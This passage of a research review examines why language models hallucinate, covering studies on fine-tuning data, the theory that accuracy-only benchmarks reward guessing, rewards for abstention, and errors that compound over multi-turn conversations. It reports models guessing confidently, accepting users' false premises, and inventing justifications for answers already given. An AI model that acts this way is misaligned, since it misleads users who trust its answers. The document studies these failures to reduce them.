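The researchers then fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on either the original or the corrected conversations. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original conversations and 23.2% after training on the corrected ones, although the corrected set was much smaller. Unlike CTRL, T5 also became more helpful, with its cooperativeness score rising from 2.97 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 4.

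These replies came from FaithDial's own test conversations, which might favour a model trained on FaithDial, but that model also hallucinated less on other datasets. On TopicalChat, it hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for a model trained on TopicalChat itself. On the original Wizard of Wikipedia, the figures were 24.2% and 48.0%. This is good evidence that flawed conversations were a cause of hallucination in these chatbots, since the researchers changed the training conversations but kept the model the same.

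The tendency to hallucinate was also reversible. When T5 was trained on the original conversations first and the corrected ones afterwards, judges found hallucinations in 20.9% of its replies, slightly fewer than when it was trained on only the corrected ones.

Training on cleaner conversations did not remove the problem, however. Only 5.6% of the checked replies in FaithDial contained hallucinations, but the model trained on FaithDial hallucinated about four times as often. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. This limits what better data can achieve, but it is compatible with the large improvement from FaithDial.

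The study's automatic scores make the improvement look bigger than it was. A classifier flagged only 4.3% of the replies from T5 trained on FaithDial, while the judges flagged 23.2%. Dziri and colleagues had trained this classifier with edited replies as examples of faithfulness and original ones as examples of hallucination, so it may have partly learned to recognise the editors' style. Researchers have since also used the collection to evaluate hallucination detectors. *VISTA* (2025), which presents a method for checking conversations turn by turn, uses 2,229 of the collection's labelled replies.

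### When the examples contain facts new to the model

Developers also fine-tune assistants on example answers, and an example can do harm even when it is entirely true. If it states a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining, fine-tuning rewards the model for asserting something it has no basis for, and the model may learn to do the same with other questions.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. To find out which facts the model already had, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of worked examples. They called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong, and highly known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten sets. They then fine-tuned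 the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, counting wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy suffered only once it had learned them. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it still answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly if the researchers stopped training when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. If they continued for 50 passes through the data, accuracy on the test questions fell to 55.8%. After 50 passes through highly known facts instead, accuracy was 98.4%, so long training alone did not cause the drop.

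Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set.

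One remedy was to keep the unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". After long training on a half-and-half mixture of known and unknown questions, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 38.8% right. The relabelled model answered 55.6% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 34 right answers instead of 39, but 21 wrong ones instead of 61. Fine-tuning on highly known facts, to avoid anything uncertain, gave lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than fine-tuning on facts the model got right only some of the time (43.6%).

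Fifty passes is far more than developers normally use, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three newer open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main example, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. They also fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its starting level.

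Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether imitation explains the damage. They taught a model which countries invented places were in, giving some places names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were just learning to answer without a basis, both kinds of name should do equal harm. But after training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the random labels.

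They explain this as interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two representations are. Names that were partly realistic did intermediate damage, as this account predicts. A training method that penalised the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the loss in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new facts.

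This result weakens the idea that models forget known facts because they copy a habit of guessing, but it does not rule out imitation on questions whose answers the model never learned. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and others in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions with replies resembling those in their unfamiliar training examples. The success of relabelling examples with "I don't know" fits both explanations, because it teaches the model to abstain and also removes new facts that could interfere with old ones.

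According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta has already acted on the finding by choosing fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. It is less clear how much the effect matters in long conversations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most experiments have used short questions that a model answers from memory.

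### Whether training text explains errors in large assistants

Developers of the largest assistants rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the 2022 audit on these assistants, though they can sometimes trace a particular error to the text it came from.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, give an unusually clear example, the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It first arose when software scanning a 1950s paper joined words from two neighbouring columns, and it reappeared decades later, probably through a mistranslation from Farsi. When the researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to continue, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers consider Common Crawl, a large collection of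 web pages, the most likely source.

A controlled experiment shows that this kind of copying can also happen in fine-tuning. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers mixed 900 clean examples with 100 false ones, some of which gave Korea as the answer instead of Canada. The fine-tuned models repeated these errors on related questions.

Such cases show that models copy errors from their training data, but not how often this causes their mistakes. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of training text for the origins of hallucinations and found that these varied greatly by subject.

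When models wrote programs that relied on non-existent software packages, between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in the text collections. Often the text was correct and the model had used the name out of context. The name might refer to a file in someone's own project, or to a package that had since been withdrawn. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text. When they described meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the story.

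Finding a name in the text does not prove that the model got it from there. Ravichander and colleagues leave causal tests to later work. For most of the models, they also had to search a substitute collection because the real training data was secret. The models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now well behind the leading ones.

For more recent assistants, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked how often an error reflects a missing fact. They tested 13 models without web search on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the rest, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in two phrasings and in both directions,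 such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered immediately. Reasoning before answering reduced this to 11% or 12%. Most of their errors on this test were therefore failures to recall facts they had stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supports this conclusion with a different method. Giving a model only the first token of the correct answer fixed a large share of errors across 16 models and seven languages. Some of those corrections may be lucky guesses, since the first token also narrows the possible answers.

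These results are evidence against bad or missing text being the main cause of such errors, but the training text still matters for recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, and it could immediately recall 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that recall depends on how a fact appeared in training. Fine-tuning may also make recall harder, since Kaplan and colleagues suggest that interference sometimes blocks access to an old fact without erasing it.

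Wikipedia is a favourable test because developers are likely to include it in their training data and its facts are relatively prominent. Text missing from the training data could easily explain a larger share of errors about local events or specialist subjects that few web pages cover.

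## The view that training and scoring reward guessing

Even training data with no false statements would be incomplete, and users would still ask about things it does not cover. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

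They explain such answers in two steps. Pretraining fits a model to text, and a model that matches the text closely will produce plausible dates even if it has not learned the right one. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to leave the guessing in place. They support the first step with a proof about base models and the second with a survey of benchmarks.

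### From judging text to writing it

A base model gives a probability to every text it could write. Anyone who can read those probabilities can use the model as a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if its probability is above a cutoff and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that does badly as a classifier must also write errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

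- **V** and **E** are the valid texts and the errors, which together make up all plausible texts. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each set. "I don't know" belongs to V.
- **err** is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- **err_iiv** is the classifier's error rate on a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, the wider body of text of which the training data is a sample. The other half are errors picked at random from E. The cutoff for accepting a text is 1/|E|.
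- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of the same texts in the training distribution.

The proof assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. Each text in E makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the classifier accepts one of these texts, the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the text adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

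Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training distribution. These rejections add r/2 to err_iiv. The model gives rejected texts a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid texts among them account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because each has probability at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

For example, suppose the training distribution always gives a certain person's birthday correctly, but the date is missing from the model's training sample. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects everything and is wrong about the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364,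 or 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

A second version of the theorem covers questions and answers. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The inequality shows that anything that makes valid text hard to recognise will also make a calibrated model write errors, but it does not identify the cause in a given case. One cause is using the wrong kind of model. An old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence about a man. If both openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Another cause is a problem that no efficient program can solve, such as decrypting a message without the key. For hallucination,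 the most important cause is probably facts that follow no pattern.

### Facts that appear only once

Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. A model's error rate on such facts therefore depends on how many of them it has never seen, and Kalai and colleagues estimate that number with a method Alan Turing devised. By that method, if a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are for species that appear there only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species.

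The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, that each person has 364 wrong dates and that there are 10^8 training examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.015. The error rate is then at least 0.18 − δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 0.08 − δ.

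Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would do about as well as the theorem allows. It memorises every answer in its training data and picks an answer at random for any other question. With 10^8 examples, its error rate would be at most slightly over 0.20.

The model just described answers every singleton correctly, because it has seen each answer once. The singletons matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from its training data.

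The theorem assumes a simplified setting in which questions come up as often in use as they did in training, each answer is random and independent of the others, and there is only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also gives only a minimum error rate. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the minimum is too low to be informative, but models rarely get capitals wrong anyway. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The singleton rate also could not have predicted the errors that Calderon and colleagues traced to failed recall, since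 the facts were in the model.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They first trained bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By repeating some facts more than others, they varied the share that appeared exactly once (the singleton rate). As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have generated false statements at a rate at least as high as the singleton rate, but these models also became less calibrated as that rate rose.

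Their second experiment kept the singleton rate fixed and changed the models' calibration. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. The result goes beyond the theorem, which proves that raising δ lowers the minimum error rate but not that the actual rate falls with it.

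This is reasonable evidence that calibration contributes to hallucination in small models and in models fine-tuned on biographies. It does not establish whether the same intervention would work in the pretraining of a large assistant. Miao and Kearns also found that the strength of the relationship varied a lot with the type of model and the data, so they draw only qualitative conclusions. The journal's two listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala, whose theory the study tests.

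### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is usually a virtue, but a calibrated model can still make errors by guessing. In the birthday example, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, since a date chosen this way is right one time in 365, but the model makes an error when it gives one of the dates anyway and that date is wrong.

Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each training text. If the texts above the cutoff have too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest to fit would lower the penalty. Training will therefore bring δ close to zero in a model flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce,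 are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

A model that always replies "I don't know" instead of guessing has an error rate of zero. Because the training distribution always gives this person's birthday, the model puts all of its probability on a reply that the distribution never contains, so δ is 1. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate below zero, which is no constraint. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as an assistant.

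Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, because a calibrated model would abstain about as often as such examples appear and still invent dates the rest of the time. A model has to abstain based on what it has learned, which the author of a web page does not know.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable for every model that a computer can run. In their proof, they list all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

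They extend this to a claim that each model is wrong infinitely often, but the proof contains a slip. It assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model still faces only one rigged question. An ordering that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Mohsin and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including an abstention. One of their examples is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly in every case, so a model that must say yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. But a model that can say "I don't know" can avoid wrong answers by leaving some cases unanswered, an alternative Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge. Kalai and colleagues accept that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy,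 because some questions have no available answer. Their argument depends on a model being able to estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong.

### How tests reward a guess

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct earns 0.01 points on average. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

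They examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine used this kind of grading. The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields). The exception, WildBench, uses a judge model to score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so even there "I don't know" could score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

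Ten benchmarks is a small sample, though they were prominent and developers often cited them. One of the four leaderboards belongs to HELM, a much larger collection that also includes questions whose correct answer is "I don't know."

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how scoring that rewards guessing affects a comparison between two OpenAI models. They asked each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA on its own, then again with an instruction saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

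| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave wrong answers almost four times as often. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini had higher accuracy. The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain. When it had to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but the share of questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was correct.

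The same problem affects research on reducing hallucinations. When Gekhman and colleagues taught a model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, it gave far fewer wrong answers but also slightly fewer right ones. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would rank the original model higher.

### Setting a penalty

Examiners have long dealt with guessing by taking points away for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT used to. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

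c − (1 − c) × L

The expected score for answering is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when c is above some threshold t, an examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should give it. The September 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version uses 3. With a penalty of 2, answering has a positive expected score at anything above 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would score better by ignoring the instruction to abstain below 75%.

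Penalties of this kind are not new in machine learning either. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in each question, a practice they call an open rubric, and that existing benchmarks should adopt it. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for adjusting its caution to each test, and no single level of caution will score best on all of them. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess more often when the penalty is low and abstain more often when it is high. They want established benchmarks to change because a separate hallucination test would do little while most other scores still reward guessing.

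Benchmarks that ask models for a confidence rating do not solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy, but a model could score perfectly on this measure by getting every answer wrong and rating its confidence in each at 0%.

Stated penalties have drawbacks, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be, so a model that follows stated thresholds well may still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary question. Errors also vary in severity, and Kalai and colleagues note that a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. The scheme covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

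### What happens when models know the penalty

A survey of benchmarks can show that an incentive exists, but not that it has changed any model. The *Nature* article also reports an experiment on four leading models of late 2025. The researchers added a simple consistency check, in which a model answers a question twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows each model's average score on SimpleQA without and with the check.

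| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point, it raised every model's score, even when the models had no information about the penalty. Changing the scoring was therefore enough to make the check worthwhile.

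Even without the check, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models evidently had some ability to hold back from guessing that they did not use by default. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that confabulations became much rarer when the instructions allowed "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the question stated that there was no penalty. This comparison is less informative because the model in this condition chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different technique.

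The models also answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but a model can become more cautious and still answer far too often. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models, reflects this distinction.

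### Rewarding abstention in training

The experiment with stated penalties changed the models' prompts but not their training. To test whether rewards create or remove guessing, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards. Several studies have done this with reinforcement learning.

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways of scoring replies during training. One gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other differs only in giving 0 for abstaining. In the training method, GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same question, and training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

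In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, two-way scoring gives an average of −0.5. The correct answer is 1.5 points above the average, and the abstention is 0.5 below it, exactly like the wrong answers. The model therefore learns to abstain less whenever one of its other attempts in the group succeeds. If the group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from it, so two-way scoring never directly reinforces abstention.

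With three-way scoring, the average in the first group is −0.25. The correct answer is 1.25 above it, the abstention is 0.25 above it and the wrong answers are 0.75 below it. The model now learns to prefer abstaining to being wrong.

The results matched this reasoning. Two-way scoring quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while three-way scoring kept it at a meaningful level. Because the two setups differed in their reward, this is direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can train a model to stop admitting ignorance.

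*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite failure in a pilot study, where the same three-way reward led a model to abstain far too much early in training and never recover. The arithmetic above suggests that this happens because many early groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training favors the abstentions in every such group, however small their advantage in points. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, their scores are identical and learning stops, so the model cannot discover that it could have answered some of the questions. *KARL* proposes a reward that takes account of what the model knows at each stage of training.

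The size of the reward for abstaining may therefore matter. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a model that gets 0 for abstaining should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Raising the abstention reward to 0.5 moves that threshold to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different abstention rewards on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training models on examples of abstention beforehand also helped them abstain when they should, if the researchers applied it carefully.

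### From benchmarks to training rewards

These experiments are good evidence that training a model with right-or-wrong rewards tends to make it guess. It is harder to show that developers use such rewards because of public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues state that benchmark scores influence the choice of data, model designs and training methods throughout development. That is plausible, and three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, but they offer no record of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because it scored lower on accuracy.

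Some of their own examples suggest that the incentive is not decisive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Developers can evidently measure and reward caution even if public leaderboards don't change.

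Developers may also use right-or-wrong rewards simply because they are the easiest to produce in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. If that is the main reason, new leaderboard rules would reduce guessing less than changing the training reward itself. A developer could separate the two explanations by keeping the training reward fixed, choosing from the same candidate models once by accuracy and once by a score that penalises wrong answers, and comparing how often the chosen models guess.

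## The view that errors build up over the conversation

Flawed examples and badly chosen rewards affect a model during training. A third explanation is that errors build up during a conversation. A model's earlier replies are part of its input, and nothing in them marks which statements are false. If the model invents a court ruling in its first reply, everything it writes next is based partly on that ruling. In most of the text that models learn from, later passages agree with earlier ones, so a continuation that fits the invented ruling will often be more probable than one that retracts it.

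Even if errors build up over a conversation, a short test could easily miss the effect. Suppose a model hallucinates in 20% of replies if none of its earlier replies contains a hallucination, and in 40% if at least one does. In the first turn (a user's message and the reply to it), the rate is 20%. Before the second reply, 20% of conversations already contain a hallucination, so the rate in that turn is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%, or 24%. Before the third, 36% do, and the rate is about 27%, only seven points higher than in the first turn. By the tenth turn, it is about 37%.

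A model may build on its own mistake, accept a false premise from the user, or lose track of a true statement from earlier in the conversation. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately.

### A model's own mistakes

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models usually began with a yes or a no and then justified it. One answer said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, the model correctly said no. In such checks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could evidently have rejected many of these claims, but made them to support an answer they had already given. These errors all occurred within single replies. Many newer models also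 reason before they answer, so they have less need to commit to an answer in the first word.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect across turns. They gave models a table of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for new words and add them to a running total, so the task required no outside knowledge. They then wrote the history themselves and varied how many of the past totals were wrong. They scored each step against the total before it, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next step wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were in late turns. This effect also appeared in larger models, but mostly not in models that reasoned before answering.

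Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and their experiment is good evidence that it exists, because they varied the errors in the history while keeping the task the same. It is less certain how far the effect carries over to factual conversation. In the addition task, wrong totals may simply set a pattern that the model continues. In a conversation, an invented ruling could also mislead the model about the law, and the addition task cannot test for that.

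### A user's false premises

The false statement may come from the user instead. Chen and colleagues class this as overreliance, and some researchers try to trace it to particular neurons that make a model too compliant.

The BullshitBench benchmark tests whether models push back on 100 questions about software, finance, law, physics and medicine that sound plausible but make no sense. One question is how switching a company's code from tabs to spaces will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. A good reply points out that the two are unrelated. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 pushed back on roughly 45% of the questions in April 2026, about the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro pushed back on about 35%, and Anthropic's Claude models led the ranking.

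These results show that some leading models often accept a false premise, but not that accepting it causes later errors. Testing that would require continuing the conversation. It could cause them, because a reply that predicts how tabs will affect customers stays in the history, where the mistake then appears in the model's reply as well as the user's message.

### Losing track of earlier information

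A model can also go wrong when everything in the conversation is true. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 209 tasks in Chinese, each set in a conversation of 12 to 76 turns. In one task, a user mentions that cat hair covers the couch and, after dozens of turns about skincare, television and yoga, asks for ten easy flowers. Lilies are toxic to cats, so a reply that recommends them fails. In another, the user sets the price of a subscription, raises it and changes it back, and the model has to give the latest price and recalculate whatever depends on it. A reply that gives an abandoned price as current is a faithfulness error.

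GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested, but it met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The score is low partly because the tasks average about 30 requirements each. A model with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 30 requirements would meet them all only 40% of the time. The researchers also picked the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly for their difficulty.

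The test conversations were based on real failures of a Chinese chatbot. To check their categories, Ye and colleagues examined another sample of conversations that a filter had marked as likely to contain problems, and found problems in 1,354 of them. Of these, 47.5% showed one of the benchmark's six kinds of failure, such as forgetting a constraint or misunderstanding what "it" refers to. The rest were mainly hallucinations, tool failures, gaps in expertise and safety problems. The researchers therefore distinguish hallucination from losing track, although some of what they call losing track would count as a faithfulness error under the broader definition.

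Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them turn by turn. Performance fell by 39% on average. When all the pieces were put in a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the splitting itself did little harm. The models tended to guess at details the user had not yet given, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on that attempt. It may therefore be hard in practice to tell whether a model has lost track of the conversation or is building on its own mistake. However, the 39% drop was in performance on tasks such as writing code, and a program can fail without containing a hallucination.

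A test's design can also cause scores to drop over turns. Ye and colleagues mention Multi-IF, a benchmark on which the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. Each turn adds new instructions while keeping the earlier ones, so later replies have more to get right, and scores can fall even if the model retains everything from earlier turns.

### Measuring hallucination over three turns

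HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, counts hallucinations themselves. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers one, a second model plays the user and writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, the tested model is instructed to include a citation in every sentence that relies on a source.

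A judge model then checks five randomly chosen claims from each reply, or all of them if there are fewer. It searches the web and opens the sources it finds, including PDFs of full papers, to check that each reference exists exactly as cited and fully supports what the reply attributes to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, but an admission by the tested model that it would need to look something up does not. For programming, where citations make little sense, the judge reads the whole reply and flags it if any installation step, import or function call is made up.

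Those rules are strict in some ways. A real case cited with the wrong year counts as a wrong reference, and a source that supports only part of a claim counts as no support, so the judge can count a true statement as a hallucination. The rules are also lenient in that the judge ignores claims without a citation and does not count a claim against the model if a website blocks the judge's access.

Human reviewers agreed with 87.9% of the judge's verdicts about content. They disagreed with about one in eight, which matters little for large differences between models but makes gaps of a few points hard to interpret.

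To save money, HalluHard tested each model on only 100 opening questions in each of the three citation subjects, but on all 200 in programming.

| Model | Average | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
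| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

*Share of sampled claims hallucinated (share of whole replies for programming), over all three turns.*

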